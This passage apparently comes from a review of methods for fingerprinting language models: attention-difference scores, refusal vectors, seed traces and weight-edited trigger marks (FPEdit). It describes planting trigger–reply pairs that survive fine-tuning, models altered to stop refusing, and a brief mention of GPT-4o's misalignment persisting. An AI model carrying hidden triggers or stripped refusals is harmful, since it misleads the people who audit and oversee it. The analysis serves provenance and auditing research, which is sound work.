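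The table doesn't prove that the number of tokens caused this fall. Each row is a single model, and the subject and type of training change along with the amount. The last three models had long additional training on Chinese text, code or mathematical text, which is closer to pretraining than to SFT. Llemma also started from CodeLlama, so the last two rows aren't independent.

The similarity of the written answers doesn't follow the token count. CodeLlama's answers stayed closest to the original model's, even though its weights had changed a great deal. Vicuna's moved furthest, perhaps because it learned to chat. This measure also doesn't separate related models from unrelated ones well, since two of 33 unrelated models scored at least 0.90, higher than the finance model.

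Preference training produced an even clearer case of behaviour changing while the weights barely moved. Zhang and colleagues tested Tulu-2-DPO, a descendant whose weights had a similarity of 0.9999 to the original model's. They used ProFlingo, which searches for odd prompt openings that make the original give a chosen reply. The original gives that reply to all 50 prompts, but Tulu-2-DPO gave it to only 2. The finance model gave it to 12 after just 5 million tokens of training.

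A high overall AttnDiff score can also hide a larger change in one subject. The finance model scored at least 0.997 on five of the six prompt subjects, but 0.953 on economics. WizardMath scored lowest on mathematics. But CodeLlama scored lowest on safety (0.906) rather than code (0.963), so the largest change isn't always in the subject a model was trained on. These scores are less certain than the overall ones because each subject has only ten prompt pairs.

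Zhang and colleagues then tried several thresholds on 36 descendants of Llama-2-7B and 33 unrelated models. At a threshold of 0.25, they detected every descendant but wrongly flagged 8 unrelated models. At 0.90, they flagged no unrelated models but missed 8 descendants. Those misses are puzzling, because all the individual scores they list for such descendants are above 0.98. Four of the "unrelated" models also had parameter similarities of at least 0.90, which separate pretraining runs practically never produce. Some models may therefore be mislabelled, and the error rates are less trustworthy than the scores in the table.

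### Refusal vectors

A fingerprint can also come from the way a model processes harmful requests. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, gave each model about 5,000 harmful prompts and 5,000 harmless ones. If μ_harmful and μ_harmless are the average activations for the two groups at one layer, the refusal vector at that layer is

r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖.

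They average these vectors over the middle 90% of the layers, rescale the result to length 1 and compare models by cosine similarity.

Xu and Sheng tested 76 derivatives of six model families and matched every one to the right family. Models from separate pretraining runs had similarities between −0.02 and 0.03, so Xu and Sheng suggest a threshold of 0.2. Fine-tuned models had similarities of 0.68 to 0.93, depending on the base model, although they elsewhere describe fine-tuned similarity as above 0.9.

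Choosing between the six families was easier than it sounds, because the number of values in each token's activation would rule out most of the wrong families without any information about refusals. Activations have 2,048 values per token in Gemma 2B, 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B and 8,192 in Falcon-40B, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change this.

Two unrelated models could refuse exactly the same requests and still produce these near-zero similarities between their refusal vectors, because separate pretraining runs arrange activations along different axes. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.016, positive or negative.

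Conversely, a refusal vector can persist while refusals disappear. Suppose a model's activation along the vector's direction averages 3 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and later layers produce a refusal whenever it exceeds 2. Fine-tuning might raise that threshold to 4. The model would then comply with most harmful requests, but the difference between the averages would still be 3 and the refusal vector would be unchanged. If fine-tuning also reduced the difference from 3 to 1, rescaling the vector to length 1 would hide the reduction.

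Xu and Sheng looked at two models that other developers had altered to stop refusing. Their refusal vectors had similarities of 0.47 and 0.50 to the original's. Xu and Sheng argue that these scores are low enough to be a sign of tampering but high enough to identify the model family. The scores are weak evidence of tampering, because other changes can lower similarity about as much or more. A pruned version of Llama 3.1 8B (one with many of its weights removed) had a similarity of only 0.30 to a compressed copy of the original, and a version trained on R1's answers had 0.57. The two altered models also descend from Llama 3, while the base model that Xu and Sheng list is Llama 3.1, so part of the drop may come from the difference between versions.

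### Marks from random initialisation

A random seed determines a language model's weights before pretraining. In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that these weights leave a mark that lasts through all later training.

Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, explain where such a mark could come from. Some layers of a model apply a function that suppresses negative numbers. The outputs therefore lean positive, which makes the outputs for two unrelated inputs partly alike. If the function replaces every negative number with 0, the average cosine similarity between them is 1/π, or about 0.32. Attention then averages over tokens. Averaging T tokens keeps the part that they share and divides the variance of the rest by T, so the similarity rises to

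(1/π) / [1/π + (1 − 1/π)/T] = T/(T + π − 1),

which is 0.98 for 128 tokens. Almost any input then leads to nearly the same final activation, and the random weights determine which tokens that activation favours.

Li and colleagues found that, with one seed, an untrained model with 1.2 billion parameters had the same top prediction for 6% of random inputs. With another seed, a different token was the top prediction for 10% of inputs. If the top predictions were spread evenly over the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each token would be the top prediction for 0.002% of inputs.

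Tong and colleagues test whether two trained models share a seed by feeding both the same random inputs. They find the outputs that both models score lowest on average, and measure how closely the two models' scores for each of these outputs rise and fall together across the inputs. They compare these correlations with those that random numbers produce, and count a p-value below 0.01 as a match.

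They trained four small models on about 10 billion tokens of web text, in the same order but from different initial weights. Each trained model matched its own initial weights, and none matched another model's in the four cases they tried. When they trained one of these models further on children's stories or on computer code, the test still identified its origin.

Tong and colleagues argue that other fingerprints are unreliable during pretraining because they reflect the training data more than the model's ancestry. After the further training on code, four rival methods failed to recognise the true descendant at a threshold of 0.8. For some of them, the threshold partly explains the failure. Parameter similarity was 0.585 for the true descendant and 0.301 for a model from another seed, so ranking the two would have given the right answer. A method that compares activations would have failed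 even with ranking, because it scored the wrong model slightly higher.

This criticism matters less for fine-tuned models. On 58 public models, SeedPrints had an AUC of 0.992, and two weight-based methods scored 0.994 and 0.995.

SeedPrints and the study by Chang and colleagues measure different properties, so their results need not conflict. Chang and colleagues found that repeating a pretraining run with the same seed barely made the two runs' refusal patterns more similar. In SeedPrints, Tong and colleagues look for a faint statistical trace in how a model responds to noise, and the average correlation between a trained model and its initial weights was only about 0.006.

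With 10,000 random inputs, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.007 for a single token, but only about 0.001 for 50 independent tokens combined. The trace therefore becomes detectable only when the test combines many tokens. A correlation of 0.006 accounts for less than 0.01% of the variation in the scores, so the initial weights can leave a detectable trace and still have almost no effect on which requests the finished model refuses.

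Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, found that the text models write can also distinguish them when they were trained on exactly the same data, even if only the seed differs. That agrees with both studies, because it shows that separate runs produce different models, but not that the initial weights caused any particular difference.

### Inserted marks

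An inserted mark allows a more controlled test of survival, because the investigator chooses the trait and can confirm that the model didn't already have it. The investigator measures the trait before insertion, after insertion and after fine-tuning. Giving an unmarked copy the same fine-tuning shows whether the new data could have produced the trait on its own. These comparisons aren't possible for a natural trait such as Qwen's preference for China, which may have been latent before anyone measured it.

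In *FPEdit*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) insert ten marks in each model. Each mark pairs a short trigger with a reply the model would otherwise be unlikely to give, such as "MODEL OWNER" with "MICROSOFT". They insert the pairs by directly editing one weight matrix in each of five or six layers, rather than by training the model on them.

Let k be the vector that enters such a matrix W when the model reads the trigger, and let v be the output that would make it give the chosen reply. For a single mark, and without the extra terms that protect other knowledge, their formula for the edit reduces to

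Δ = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (‖k‖² + 1).

When another vector x enters the matrix, the edit changes the output in proportion to k · x, so it does not affect text whose vectors are perpendicular to k.

The same geometry may help a mark survive fine-tuning. Each training step changes W by a sum of terms, one for each training token, and each term acts only along the vector that entered W for that token. If those vectors are all orthogonal to k, the step doesn't change how W responds to the trigger. The protection is incomplete because training also changes earlier layers, which changes k.

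Wang and colleagues inserted marks into GPT-J-6B, LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, then fine-tuned the models for three passes on one of three general instruction datasets. Between 94% and 100% of the marks survived, whether the fine-tuning was full-parameter or used LoRA.

| Fine-tuning dataset | Examples | Examples seen over three passes | Small run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 15,000 | 45,000 | Yes |
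| Dolly 2 | 15,000 | 45,000 | Yes |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 52,000 | 156,000 | No |

The models are too similar in size to show whether larger ones keep their marks better. The counting method may also hide some weakening. A mark counts as retained if the model's answer starts with the chosen reply, even if the probability of that reply has fallen from 99% to 55%.

The way a developer inserts a mark seems to affect how long it lasts. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which later fine-tuning overwrote marks inserted by SFT. Xu and Sheng tested two methods that insert secret responses and recovered those responses in only 52% and 58% of 48 cases. Those cases included merged and compressed models as well as fine-tuned ones, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with FPEdit's.

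FPEdit is good evidence that a specific learned response can survive fine-tuning on 15,000 unrelated examples. This makes it more plausible that an unwanted response could too, as a little of GPT-4o's misalignment did after 10,000 harmless conversations. But FPEdit's fine-tuning data presumably never included the triggers. A response to something that appears in the data, such as a common question, might disappear much sooner.

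An experimenter could test this by inserting several marks, some with triggers that resemble the fine-tuning data and some with triggers that don't. They could then measure the probability of each mark's reply after fine-tuning on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples, the sizes used in the LLM DNA experiment, to see how quickly each mark fades.

### Why durable fingerprints say little about other traits

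A mark can identify a model's ancestry but be unrelated to its behaviour. SeedPrints measures responses to random vectors that no user would send. Wang and colleagues designed their marks to leave everything else unchanged, and the models' average scores on 20 standard tests hardly changed. An auditor who found either mark in a suspect model wouldn't know from it whether the model still refuses dangerous requests or gives careful medical advice.

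Marks in a model's ordinary writing are more closely tied to how it behaves, but fine-tuning can change them. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) reports that stylistic habits reveal which model wrote a text, and that fine-tuning can modify them. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) reports that even LoRA versions of the same base model can be distinguished by their text. This is evidence more of change than of survival, because differences between versions of one model must come from the fine-tuning.

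Selection also affects these results, because people who design fingerprints look for properties that survive fine-tuning and discard the rest. Suppose a model has 1,000 measurable properties and fine-tuning destroys 950 of them. A careful search would still find the 50 durable ones, and a paper on the best five could report nearly perfect survival. Those five would be useful for identifying models, but readers couldn't tell from them that 95% of the properties had been lost.

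*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2026) describes optimising prompts so that a model's preferences between tokens stay consistent after further training. The method worked well on about 700 variants of five base models, but the prompts were selected for that stability.

AttnDiff's high scores also depend on choices in its design. When Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary attention patterns, without subtracting one prompt's pattern from the other's, CodeLlama scored 0.51 and Llemma 0.29. The unrelated Llama 3 8B scored 0.48, so ordinary attention patterns didn't reliably survive the longest training. Zhang and colleagues also compared settings on 11 descendants of Llama-2-7B, including all six in the table above, so the near-perfect scores for those six partly reflect fitting the method to them.

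In the conference version of *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that most evaluations test models only after fine-tuning, when detection is much easier, and warn that this could give "a false sense of safety".

Choosing properties before seeing the results gives a fairer estimate. Wu, Zhao and Chen fixed their 250 prompts before comparing any models. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B had an overlap of 0.81, or about 18 of the 20 favoured tokens. The three models trained on R1's answers had an average overlap of 0.39 with their bases, or about 11 of 20. These models had far more post-training than a small run provides, so a small run would probably preserve more. But their overlaps are well below the 0.99 typical of methods designed to detect ancestry.
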